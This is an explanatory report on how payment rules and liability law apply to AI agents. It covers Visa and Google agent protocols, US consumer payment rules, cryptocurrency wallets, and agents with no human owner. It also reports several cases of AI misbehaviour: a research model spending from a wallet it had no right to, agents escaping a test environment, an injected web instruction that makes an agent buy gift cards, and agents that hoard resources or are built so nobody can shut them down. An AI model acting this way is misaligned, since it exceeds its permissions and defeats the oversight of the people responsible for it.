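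This compromise protects users only as well as the company holding their names protects the list. Thieves could steal it, and a government without independent courts could demand it. Splitting the records among several companies would limit the damage from any one leak, but an investigator would have more companies to ask.

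## What do payment systems require before an agent can spend?

To pay by card or bank transfer, an AI agent needs the account of a person or company whose identity a bank has checked. New schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Google still require this account holder and add a record of what the account holder allowed the agent to buy. Cryptocurrency doesn't require an account holder, because any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend from it. The identity of the wallet's owner usually matters only when the money reaches an exchange, a shop or a company that can freeze it.

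### Borrowing a customer's account

Before a US bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify her identity. When she pays by card, the store's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. That bank can refuse the payment within seconds or block the card. If she disputes a charge, the bank can take the money back from the store through a chargeback.

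An agent that has the water filter shopper's card number spends her money in her name, and her bank applies the same controls to it as it would to her. But the bank uses those controls to check for signs of fraud, so it would probably approve the $190 order at a store she often uses.

### How card networks recognise agents

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent digitally signs its requests to a store's website, and the store checks the signature against Visa's registry of agents, according to VentureBeat. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* states that a store needs to know whether the agent is recognised, whether it acts for a particular authenticated user, and whether that user told it to make the purchase. Signed requests would address Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself.

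Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa ties each token to a specific agent, so a copied token should be much less useful to a thief than a card number. Mastercard (2025) launched its version, Agent Pay, in April 2025. In March 2026 it added Verifiable Intent, a specification developed with Google for recording what a customer approved.

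Visa's rules also require companies that offer these agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records of each transaction, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) by the US law firm Goodwin. Goodwin adds that banks may restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards.

In June 2026 Visa connected its network to ChatGPT. Users can cap spending, limit which merchants the agent may use and require their own approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI had retired an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, in March. It made frequent errors, and few merchants wanted to pay its 4% fee, Ortutay and Sweet report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026).

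In principle, the new arrangement reaches the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, but that figure does not measure how many purchases agents make. Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first. Mastercard has started on a smaller scale, with agents that buy services for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop.

### One purchase through AP2

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*). AP2 covers card and cryptocurrency payments. The number of partners is weak evidence of use, since a company can support a standard long before its customers pay with it.

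The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on "mandates", signed records of what the user allows. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. The user can approve the final order herself, or she can approve conditions in advance and let the agent finish alone. If the water filter shopper chose the second way, the purchase would go like this:

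1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One allows it to buy a single filter for her model of refrigerator, and the other allows it to pay up to $40 before Friday. Both include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
2. A screen that AP2 calls the trusted surface, perhaps in a wallet app on her phone, shows her the conditions, and she signs. Ordinary code has to run this screen, with no language model involved, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.
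3. The agent chooses a filter, and the store sends it an order with the item and price, signed by the store.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the store's order, a short code computed from its text, which ties them to that order alone.
5. The company that holds her card details, called the credential provider, checks the payment against her conditions and releases a payment credential.
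6. The store checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets her conditions. The store's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The store and the processor each return a receipt.

An order for six filters at $190 should fail two checks. The credential provider would see that the price exceeded $40, and the store would see that she had allowed only one filter. If both let the order through, her signed conditions and the store's signed order would show the mistake, and the two companies would have to settle which should have caught it.

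If a purchase is disputed, the agent and the store can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network can produce the payment mandate and its receipt. An investigator recomputes the hashes to check that all four records belong to the same order and that nobody has changed them. AP2 does not set out how to decide the dispute, how long companies must keep the records or how one company gets them from another. A bank might therefore have proof of what the customer agreed to pay but have to ask the store what the customer agreed to buy.

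AP2 also lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's signature. The evidence that the user agreed is then only as reliable as the provider's statement that she did.

A more ordinary problem is that the agent writes the conditions she signs. If it enters the wrong refrigerator model and she signs without noticing, the wrong filter will pass every check. The store will then have her signature on the mistake, which leaves her worse off than if there had been no mandate.

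### Who pays when an agent overspends

American law has separate rules for debit cards, credit cards and business transfers. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account, and it limits what she owes for an "unauthorized" transfer. It defines this as a transfer that a person other than the consumer started without actual authority and that gave her no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom she "furnished" her card or code, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

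The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is fully liable for what that person spends, according to *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* by SHAZAM, a US debit network.

Suppose a thief steals a cardholder's debit card and spends $190. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she owes at most $50, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If she waits longer, she may owe up to $500, and there is no limit for some later transfers if she still hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends her statement. The bank cannot charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. But if she gave her card to an agent that overspent by mistake, she probably owes the full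 $190.

It would not help her to argue that an agent is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human or an organisation, and that she therefore never furnished her card to one. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than her started it, and if the agent is her tool, she started it herself. If a court treats the company that sells the agent as the person, she furnished her card to that company. Goodwin considers disputes between customers and their banks largely settled in the banks' favour, and the regulation's wording supports that view.

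Some banks' advisers are less confident. Lande, of the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers. This duty seems a smaller risk to banks, because a bank that paid exactly what the store requested has made no error itself.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a customer whom a criminal tricks into giving up her account details does not count as having furnished them, so she would be protected against a fake shopping agent that steals her card number. No rule settles what happens if her real agent follows instructions that a criminal hid on a web page and buys him gift cards. A court could treat this as theft by the criminal or as overspending by an agent she had trusted with her card. Theft seems the better description, since she never dealt with the criminal and gained nothing.

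| How the user paid | Main rule when the agent exceeds its instructions | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Regulation E: a customer who gave access is liable until she tells the bank to stop | The customer |
| Credit card | Regulation Z: apparent authority is enough, but she can dispute goods she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | Often the store |
| Transfer from a business account | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A: the payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The business |

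A shopper who lets an agent buy things is therefore safer with a credit card. If she uses a debit card, she should tell her bank when she stops using the agent, because cancelling her subscription may not count as notice. Goodwin warns that the protection credit cards offer gives customers a reason to claim a delivery problem when they simply regret a purchase. The store pays when these claims succeed, and its payment processor may penalise or drop it if chargebacks become too frequent.

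Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, told Ortutay and Sweet that disputes over agents' purchases would follow essentially the same rules as any others. Visa will ask whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant handled the sale correctly. He accepted that the answer might change if both had done everything right but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and records to prevent such cases, such as the purchase of the wrong water filter.

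The law is least settled on claims by the user against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight within all the user's stated limits, but leaves her only an hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch a connection. The user never said that she needed to make the connection, and a court would have to decide whether she had to say so. Following Visa's rules protects the company from the network's fines but not from her claim.

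Regulators have added little so far. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Britain's Treasury has consulted on payments by agents. U.S. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said in June that he worried whether there was enough "legal certainty" when an agent's payment goes wrong (Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026)).

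### Wallets that need only a key

A cryptocurrency wallet has an address, which anyone can see, and a secret key. The wallet's owner spends from it by using the key to sign a payment. The computers that run the blockchain, a shared record of all payments, check the signature and the balance. These checks do not require a name or reveal whether a person or a program signed.

They also can't check whether the signer had any right to the money. *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026) describes a case from June 26, 2026. An OpenAI research model was assigned to set up trading software on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but nobody had given it a funded account. It found a public seed phrase, the list of words from which software computes a wallet's keys, and used it to spend from that wallet without permission. Coins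 on a test network are worth nothing, but the same signature would have worked on real ones.

Agents that pay this way mostly use stablecoins, especially USDC, according to Wenbin Wu's *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026). A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Most of the agents have preset spending limits. Payment tools for agents are becoming easier to get. In November 2026 the blockchain network Base added wallets that let agents receive and spend money (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*), and in December Coinbase described a tool that lets them send funds (EconoTimes, *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions*).

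Coinbase also introduced x402, a way for programs to pay for things on the web. Its name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers reserved for "Payment Required" in the 1990s. When an agent asks a weather service for a forecast, the service replies with this code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, and repeats its request with the payment attached. The service checks the payment and sends the forecast.

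The agent needs no card and no account with the weather service. This suits purchases of a fraction of a cent, where card fees would exceed the price. Visa has said it is working with Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402, which could let agents approved by Visa make these purchases. Sellers can still choose to accept payment without checking who is paying.

### Where someone asks for a name

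Turning cryptocurrency into dollars in a bank account usually requires an exchange. In the United States, exchanges have to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. An investigator can follow payments on the public blockchain from an agent's wallet to an exchange, then ask the exchange whose account received them. Merchants that deliver goods will also have a delivery address, however the buyer paid, but a seller of computing time or data doesn't need the buyer's name or address.

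Issuers of the largest stablecoins can intervene more directly, by blocking a wallet from moving their tokens even if they don't know who owns it. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the issuers it permits to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer. They must also have an anti-money-laundering programme and verify the identity of their account holders. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

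The identity rule covers people who hold an account with the issuer, for example to buy tokens from it directly. An agent that receives USDC from another wallet may never deal with the issuer. The issuer can freeze those tokens but may have no name to give to a court. The Act covers only payment stablecoins, so it doesn't require creators of other tokens to be able to freeze them.

Even without such a duty, issuers have sometimes undone a theft. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes how Yearn, a cryptocurrency investment service, recovered about $2.4 million after an attack. The issuer of one stolen token destroyed the tokens in the attacker's wallet and created replacements under Yearn's control. In another case, a freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker had a second way to approve payments, and 78.5% of the funds were lost.

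### Lobstar Wilde

On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make a million dollars. The agent ran on OpenClaw and had an account on X. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts to people who asked for help. The fullest report is SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

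Two days later, a user calling himself "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who he claimed had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, about 53 million tokens.

Pash traced the mistake to a crash. After he restarted the agent, it still had its notes and personality files but had lost the information that it already owned the tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, then checked its balance of about 52 million and treated all of it as the new purchase. Pash had also chosen to give the agent desires and autonomy rather than many restrictions.

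Reports of the loss vary. SolanaFloor and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put it at about $441,000, and Pash called it $450,000 in the title of his post. ForkLog quotes the agent as writing that it had given away "a quarter million dollars". The larger figures multiply the number of tokens by the market price, but nobody could have sold that many at that price. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, about 9% of their value at the market price.

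The tokens had also cost Pash nothing, and his $50,000 was not part of the transfer. The publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, which generated fees for the agent. By the end of the weekend, its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000.

Pash had announced that the agent was his, so nobody had to trace it to its owner, but that did not help him undo the payment. He had no bank to ask for a chargeback, and LOBSTAR was not a stablecoin with an issuer that had to be able to freeze it. Solana lets a token's creator keep the power to freeze it, but creators of such joke tokens usually give up that power to reassure buyers. Freezing the tokens would also have been too late once the recipient had sold them.

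Pash could perhaps have sued. Courts can order someone to return money he received by mistake, and a man who asked for $320 could hardly have believed that the agent meant to send him $441,000. But Pash would have needed the man's real name, which X or an exchange might have had. A spending limit would have been much cheaper than a lawsuit. If the wallet had rejected any transfer above $500, the agent's confusion would have led only to a failed payment.

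### Deposits instead of chargebacks

Someone who rents an agent from a company and pays in cryptocurrency has no card issuer to complain to. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute in which the company makes specific promises, such as never paying more than a set amount at once, and locks up money in a blockchain program. Software records what the agent does and regularly sends the user a signed code computed from the record, so the company cannot later alter the record undetected.

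A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a deposit, which she loses if she is wrong. An independent verifier then checks the record. If the claim is right, the program pays her from the company's money. If the company does not produce the record within three days, she wins automatically.

In tests on three existing collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and wrongly reported one in 6.7% of the others. It caught more than 90% of cases in which an attacker had hijacked the agent, but fewer than 20% of violations in airline and retail customer service, mostly because the agents had recorded the user's permission only in ordinary conversation, which the checking program could not interpret. When the agents had to record permissions in a fixed format, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%.

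The running cost is under one cent per session, but the company has to keep its money locked up. The user is paid only if the reserve still has money in it, and the payment is fixed, so it may be much less than she lost. Hua and colleagues also note that a company that knows how to make its own agent break a promise could pose as a customer, file claims against itself and empty the reserve before any real customer files a claim.

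## Which of these controls fail when no responsible person stands behind the agent?

When no responsible person stands behind an agent, its victims lose most of their chances of compensation, because a court can only order a person or company to pay. They can still seek compensation from the developer if they can identify it and it has money. Other people can usually still stop the agent. A cloud host can switch off the machine it runs on, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens, without knowing who is behind it. Nearly all agents today still have a person or firm behind them, though courts have already dealt with simpler software that nobody admitted to running.

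### Four ways to lose the user

Suppose that instead of ordering six wrong water filters, the shopping agent breaks into a small online store's database while looking for a discount. The store spends $60,000 on repairs and on warning its customers. To keep the example simple, the user built this agent herself. She rents the server it runs on and pays a large developer for access to its model.

The store may be unable to find out who she is. If she rented the server under a false name, the store can file a "John Doe" lawsuit and try to trace her. But a California court will normally dismiss the case if the store has not served her with the papers within three years.

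She may also live beyond the court's reach. Location made a great difference to the founders of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from by mixing many people's deposits. An American jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025, and a Dutch court had already convicted Alexey Pertsev, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The US Treasury imposed sanctions on a third founder, Roman Semenov, but he was still at large in April 2025, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). If the user were in Semenov's position, the store could win a judgment but collect only from property she had in the United States or in a country that would enforce the judgment.

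If she is within reach but has no money, the store can sue her as usual but will struggle to collect. A judge can award $60,000 against a student with $400 in the bank, and bankruptcy will usually cancel a debt that arose from carelessness. An order to turn off the agent can still work, because the judge can jail her for disobeying it.

The user may also die while her agent keeps paying for its server from a cryptocurrency wallet that receives small fees. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their principals die. The store can claim against her estate if the break-in happened before her death, but if it happens two years later, her heirs have probably divided everything she owned. They may legally own the wallet too, without having its key or knowing that the agent exists, and a court would be unlikely to call them careless.

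### What the store can still do

| Control | Legal dependence | Practical dependence | What remains without a responsible user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Yes | No | Nothing |
| User liability | Yes | No | A claim on any property she left within the court's reach |
| Developer liability | Yes, on the developer | No | The whole claim, if the developer is identifiable and can pay |
| Platform terms | Yes, for a contract claim | Yes, for a block or ban | Blocking the agent; closing its account |
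| Revocation | No | Yes | Cancelling the key; switching off the server |
| Tracing | No | Yes | Finding the server, the wallet and the suppliers |
| Payments | Yes, for deciding who bears a loss | Yes, for refusing or freezing money | Refusing a card; freezing a token |

Vicarious liability fails completely, because the store needs someone to treat as the employer. That would be true even if courts adopted Lior's proposal to extend it to AI agents. User liability fails less completely, since the store can still take any money or equipment the user left behind.

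The store could win a claim against the developer without knowing who gave the agent its task. It would have to prove that the developer was careless in releasing or supervising a model that breaks into computers. The developer would probably tell the jury that the missing user was mostly to blame. But if a California court allowed a negligence claim for this kind of loss and the jury found the developer 20% at fault, the store could still collect the full $60,000 from the developer, which would then have to find the user to recover her $48,000 share. The claim fails if nobody can identify the developer either, for example because a stranger retrained an open-weight model and published it under a false name.

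When no responsible person stands behind an agent, a platform can't enforce its terms as a contract, but it can still block the agent for breaking them. Amazon could sue over Comet only because it could name Perplexity, whereas to block Muse it needed only a way to recognise the agent. Similarly, a store can close the account of a customer who has died.

Revocation works even if the user gave the developer and the host a false name. Neither can shut off an open-weight model running on the user's home computer, but someone has to pay for that computer's electricity and internet connection, so the agent is unlikely to keep running long after its owner is gone.

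An investigator could still trace the agent to the server and ask the server's host to switch it off. But if no human was left behind the agent, she could not establish thin identity, the link to a human.

Payment rules are harder to apply when there is no customer behind the agent, because the bank has no one whose authorisation it can check. The bank can still refuse the payment, and a stablecoin issuer can still freeze the tokens in the agent's wallet. But freezing the tokens does not pay the store. A court would have to decide who should get them, and the wallet may hold only a few hundred dollars if the agent pays for its servers month by month.

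The store can therefore probably get the agent stopped in all these situations, but it will probably recover its $60,000 only if the developer was careless or the wallet holds an unusually large amount of money.

### Ownerless software in court

Blockchain developers have tried for years to build services that nobody owns. When American regulators acted against two of these services, the results depended largely on whether anyone could still control the software.

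A company called bZeroX ran a program that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control of the program to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members use tokens to vote on what a shared program does. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such bets in the United States, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

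The CFTC sued the DAO itself in September 2022. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the papers through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Judge William Orrick accepted this form of delivery. He also found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, an old category for clubs and other groups that act together without forming a company. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 he imposed a penalty of $643,542, prohibited further violations and ordered the removal of the website (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023).

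Orrick relied on the token holders' power to update the program, pause trading or direct money to users by voting. But his order makes the DAO pay and names no individual holder. The founders of the earlier company, whom the CFTC could identify, had to pay $250,000 in a settlement, Blockworks reports. In March 2023, another federal court in California had let customers who lost money in a hack of the same software argue that the token holders were partners, each of whom might owe the entire loss.

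The Ooki ruling is a weak precedent because the defendant did not appear, and a judge then generally has to accept the claimant's factual allegations. DL News reported that the ruling should have little or no impact on other DAOs. The CFTC also counted as members only the holders who had voted. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, objected that this would discourage people from voting. Joke tokens tied to AI agents, such as Lobstar Wilde's, normally give their holders no vote over the agent, so a court could hardly treat those holders as the group that ran it.

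Tornado Cash's developers gave up control more thoroughly. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's ability to change or delete its central programs. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the service because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The Treasury relied on laws that let the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

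The trial court sided with the Treasury, reasoning partly that the programs earned revenue for the DAO behind Tornado Cash, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owns a program that nobody can alter, withdraw or keep others from using. It added that the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans from their money, because the programs kept running.

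The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but stressed that the court had distinguished these programs from ones that someone can still change, and had not decided whether Tornado Cash could be sanctioned as an organisation (Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*). Van Loon therefore covers one kind of code under particular sanctions laws. It did not protect Storm, whom the jury convicted less than five months after the sanctions ended.

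An AI agent would rarely be as hard to stop as Tornado Cash's programs, because a large AI model needs powerful specialised computers, whose owners can turn them off. Tornado Cash's programs are small enough to run on every computer that maintains the Ethereum blockchain, and interfering with such a program can require changing the whole network. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that dealing with a single program, an investment fund called The DAO, took a disputed change to Ethereum in 2016.

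### Do agents still need a principal?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that an agent that earned enough to cover its running costs would no longer need a human sponsor. They expect such agents soon, but note that an agent lacks the legal identity needed to pass a bank's checks, that platforms can suspend its accounts, and that there is little evidence that any agent has supported itself for long.

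Part of that evidence is a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Getting paid may be harder than doing the work. *The Digital Identity Problem for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kristy AI, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes how the agent failed to earn $100 because every platform it could have been paid through required proof of a human identity. This is one anecdote, and readers cannot tell how much of it a human wrote.

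Agents that have received large sums got them mostly from people who found them entertaining. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot that asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. The paper calls this an investment, but it was closer to a gift than to payment for work. Supporters then created a joke token whose total market value briefly reached $1 billion. Lobstar Wilde's income also came from people trading a token. Both agents had a known creator, and neither case shows that an agent can cover its costs with what it earns from customers.

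Some projects are trying to remove the creator as well. Hu and Rong describe agents designed so that even the person who launched them cannot control them or shut them down. Responsibility then spreads across designers, hosts, token holders and others, each of whom can blame the rest. Qu and colleagues observe that most of these experiments depend on income from joke tokens, and that a platform could end this income by changing its policies.

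Technical standards for identifying agents mostly assume a principal too. Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, finds that current drafts either require a person or organisation behind each agent or do not define what happens without one. Morrison proposes a register in which an ownerless agent could pay to enrol itself and then receive money when others looked up its record. The operator could later withdraw the agent's right to be paid. Morrison's draft, which is not an adopted standard, would give an ownerless agent a stable address but no money from which to compensate anyone.

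An agent might also lose its principal without anyone planning it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to keep money, passwords and computing power, because losing them would frustrate the goal. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 while pursuing a much narrower aim, though they kept running on OpenAI's computers.

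Agents need a principal today mainly because they need bank accounts, platform accounts and someone to pay the bills. An agent with its own money would have fewer of these needs but would still depend on its suppliers. Qu and colleagues accept that an agent can be disabled by shutting down its host, however much money the agent has. They add that an agent able to move between hosts would be harder to stop, and that control by large companies would make such agents rarer but not impossible.

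### A company with no members

An agent cannot be a legal person, but it might be able to run one. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that US law already permits this. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a founder who forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts rules that require the company to do whatever a program decides, transfers the program to the company and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but no human member is left to overrule the program.

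The founder's resignation is the doubtful step. Under a model statute on which more than twenty states have based their own, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, reads this as a default that the company's own rules can change. New York's statute expressly lets a company replace the standard 180 days with another period. If a court insisted that every company have a member, the founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and resign from both.

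The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue with nobody able to overrule the program that runs it, because that defeats the purpose of the statutes. Bayern replies that it is hard to see who could challenge the company, or where a judge would draw the line. A company with thousands of members who may act only unanimously is lawful, and in practice its members cannot overrule the program either. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the technique works and finds it alarming. Bayern quotes his warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting it.

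Scherer is probably right about what legislators intended, but Bayern has a good case based on the wording of the statutes. No court appears to have settled the question. If one state accepted such companies, others would probably recognise them, because the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal rules.

The hacked store could be better off suing a memberless company than an ownerless wallet. The company would have a registered name, an address for legal papers and property that a court could seize. A state could regulate or dissolve it. If the program failed to hire a lawyer, the store would win by default, as the CFTC did against Ooki DAO. But the store could collect no more than the company owned, which might be $500.

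The founder could still be liable, because an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own carelessness, and launching an agent that breaks into stores may well be careless. The company would also have trouble opening a bank account, since US banks generally have to identify an individual who controls a company before accepting it as a customer.

### Who should answer instead?

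The simplest proposal is to hold whoever launches an ownerless agent liable for what it does later. Qu and colleagues would combine this with powers to freeze or seize the agent's funds. They would also extend liability to people who materially enable or benefit from the launch, especially if they left out required safeguards. This would stop a founder from escaping liability by resigning from a company or throwing away a password.

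It would be much less effective against a founder who was anonymous, dead or bankrupt. Qu and colleagues concede that people who launch agents as experiments or for malicious reasons may not fear a lawsuit. The word "enable" could also cover too many people, including a volunteer who wrote one piece of open-source code. Requiring the founder to deposit money before the launch would leave funds for claims if she died or went bankrupt. If she had left $50,000 with an insurer, the store could recover most of its loss without finding her. But hosts would have to refuse agents without a deposit, and some hosts abroad would accept them.

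Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI agents. Like Bayern's company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its managing agent could use to give other agents limited permissions. An agreement made without the certificate would not bind the company, so anyone doing business with an agent would have a reason to ask for it.

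The owners would be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the A-corp itself could lose its money. Arbel and colleagues think this would influence the agents, because agents need resources to achieve their goals. Cheong and colleagues' objection that software has nothing to lose is weaker against an agent that controls a company's bank account. *On the Loose* warns about agents' tendency to hold on to money and computing power, but that tendency would let courts influence them by threatening to take those resources away. Deterrence would still fail against an agent that expected to finish its task before any court could act, or that did not connect the penalty with what it had done.

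A-corps would work better for deals than for break-ins, because a store can refuse to sell to an agent without a certificate, but a hacker does not show one. Arbel and colleagues also respond to worries that agents might behave well only until they were powerful enough not to, and that AI-run companies could gradually take economic power away from people. Formal human ownership only partly addresses the second worry if the owners just collect the profits and leave every decision to the agents.

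In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would let some agents be legal persons without human owners. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can divide up. An agent could be legally able to make contracts and face penalties without getting a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious. Lawmakers could make this the default for any agent whose owner nobody can find.

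Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They model this on the arrest of ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

The comparison with ships works well for an agent's money but badly for its software. A ship is valuable, is in one place and has to enter a port, and its owner often comes to court to get it back. An agent's program may be worth nothing to a buyer, and another copy may be running elsewhere. Courts can also already seize some property without creating a new legal person. In 2020, for example, the US government filed a forfeiture case against 280 cryptocurrency accounts that it linked to North Korean hackers. Private victims have fewer ways to do this, but a narrow law letting them claim against an ownerless wallet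 might achieve most of what legal personhood would.

Qu and colleagues warn that giving agents full legal personhood could shield firms from liability. A firm could launch an agent as an independent person, give it $1,000, take the profits through a contract and tell victims to sue the agent. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the firm liable as well, but personhood would then add little when there is a firm to sue.

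Another approach is to prevent the harm by changing the agent. Arbel and colleagues cite *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. Under their proposal, the law would give such agents duties but no rights. Older proposals would have translated statutes into computer code, but *Law-Following AI* points out that current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

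Training an agent to obey the law could still work when no user can be held responsible. A shopping agent that reliably obeyed computer crime law would leave the store's database alone even if its owner was abroad or dead. But this control depends on a developer who trains the agent that way, and people can retrain an open-weight model to ignore the law. Laws are also vague and differ between countries, so an agent would often have to guess what is legal. Qu and colleagues expect such training to reduce crime by self-funding agents without preventing it completely. If the training fails, the store still needs someone to pay for the damage.

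Some American states have moved in the opposite direction from Leibo and colleagues. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to AI, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws stop a firm from presenting its agent as an independent person who should take the blame. But they do not identify anyone else to sue when the firm or user is missing, and they would also obstruct a limited form of personhood designed to help victims.

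They also do not clearly prohibit Bayern's memberless company, because a court could recognise the LLC as a legal person without recognising the program that runs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 addresses this more directly by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as managers, directors or officers of a company. A founder could still try to avoid the ban by naming a human manager who always did what the program decided, but the store would then have a person to sue.
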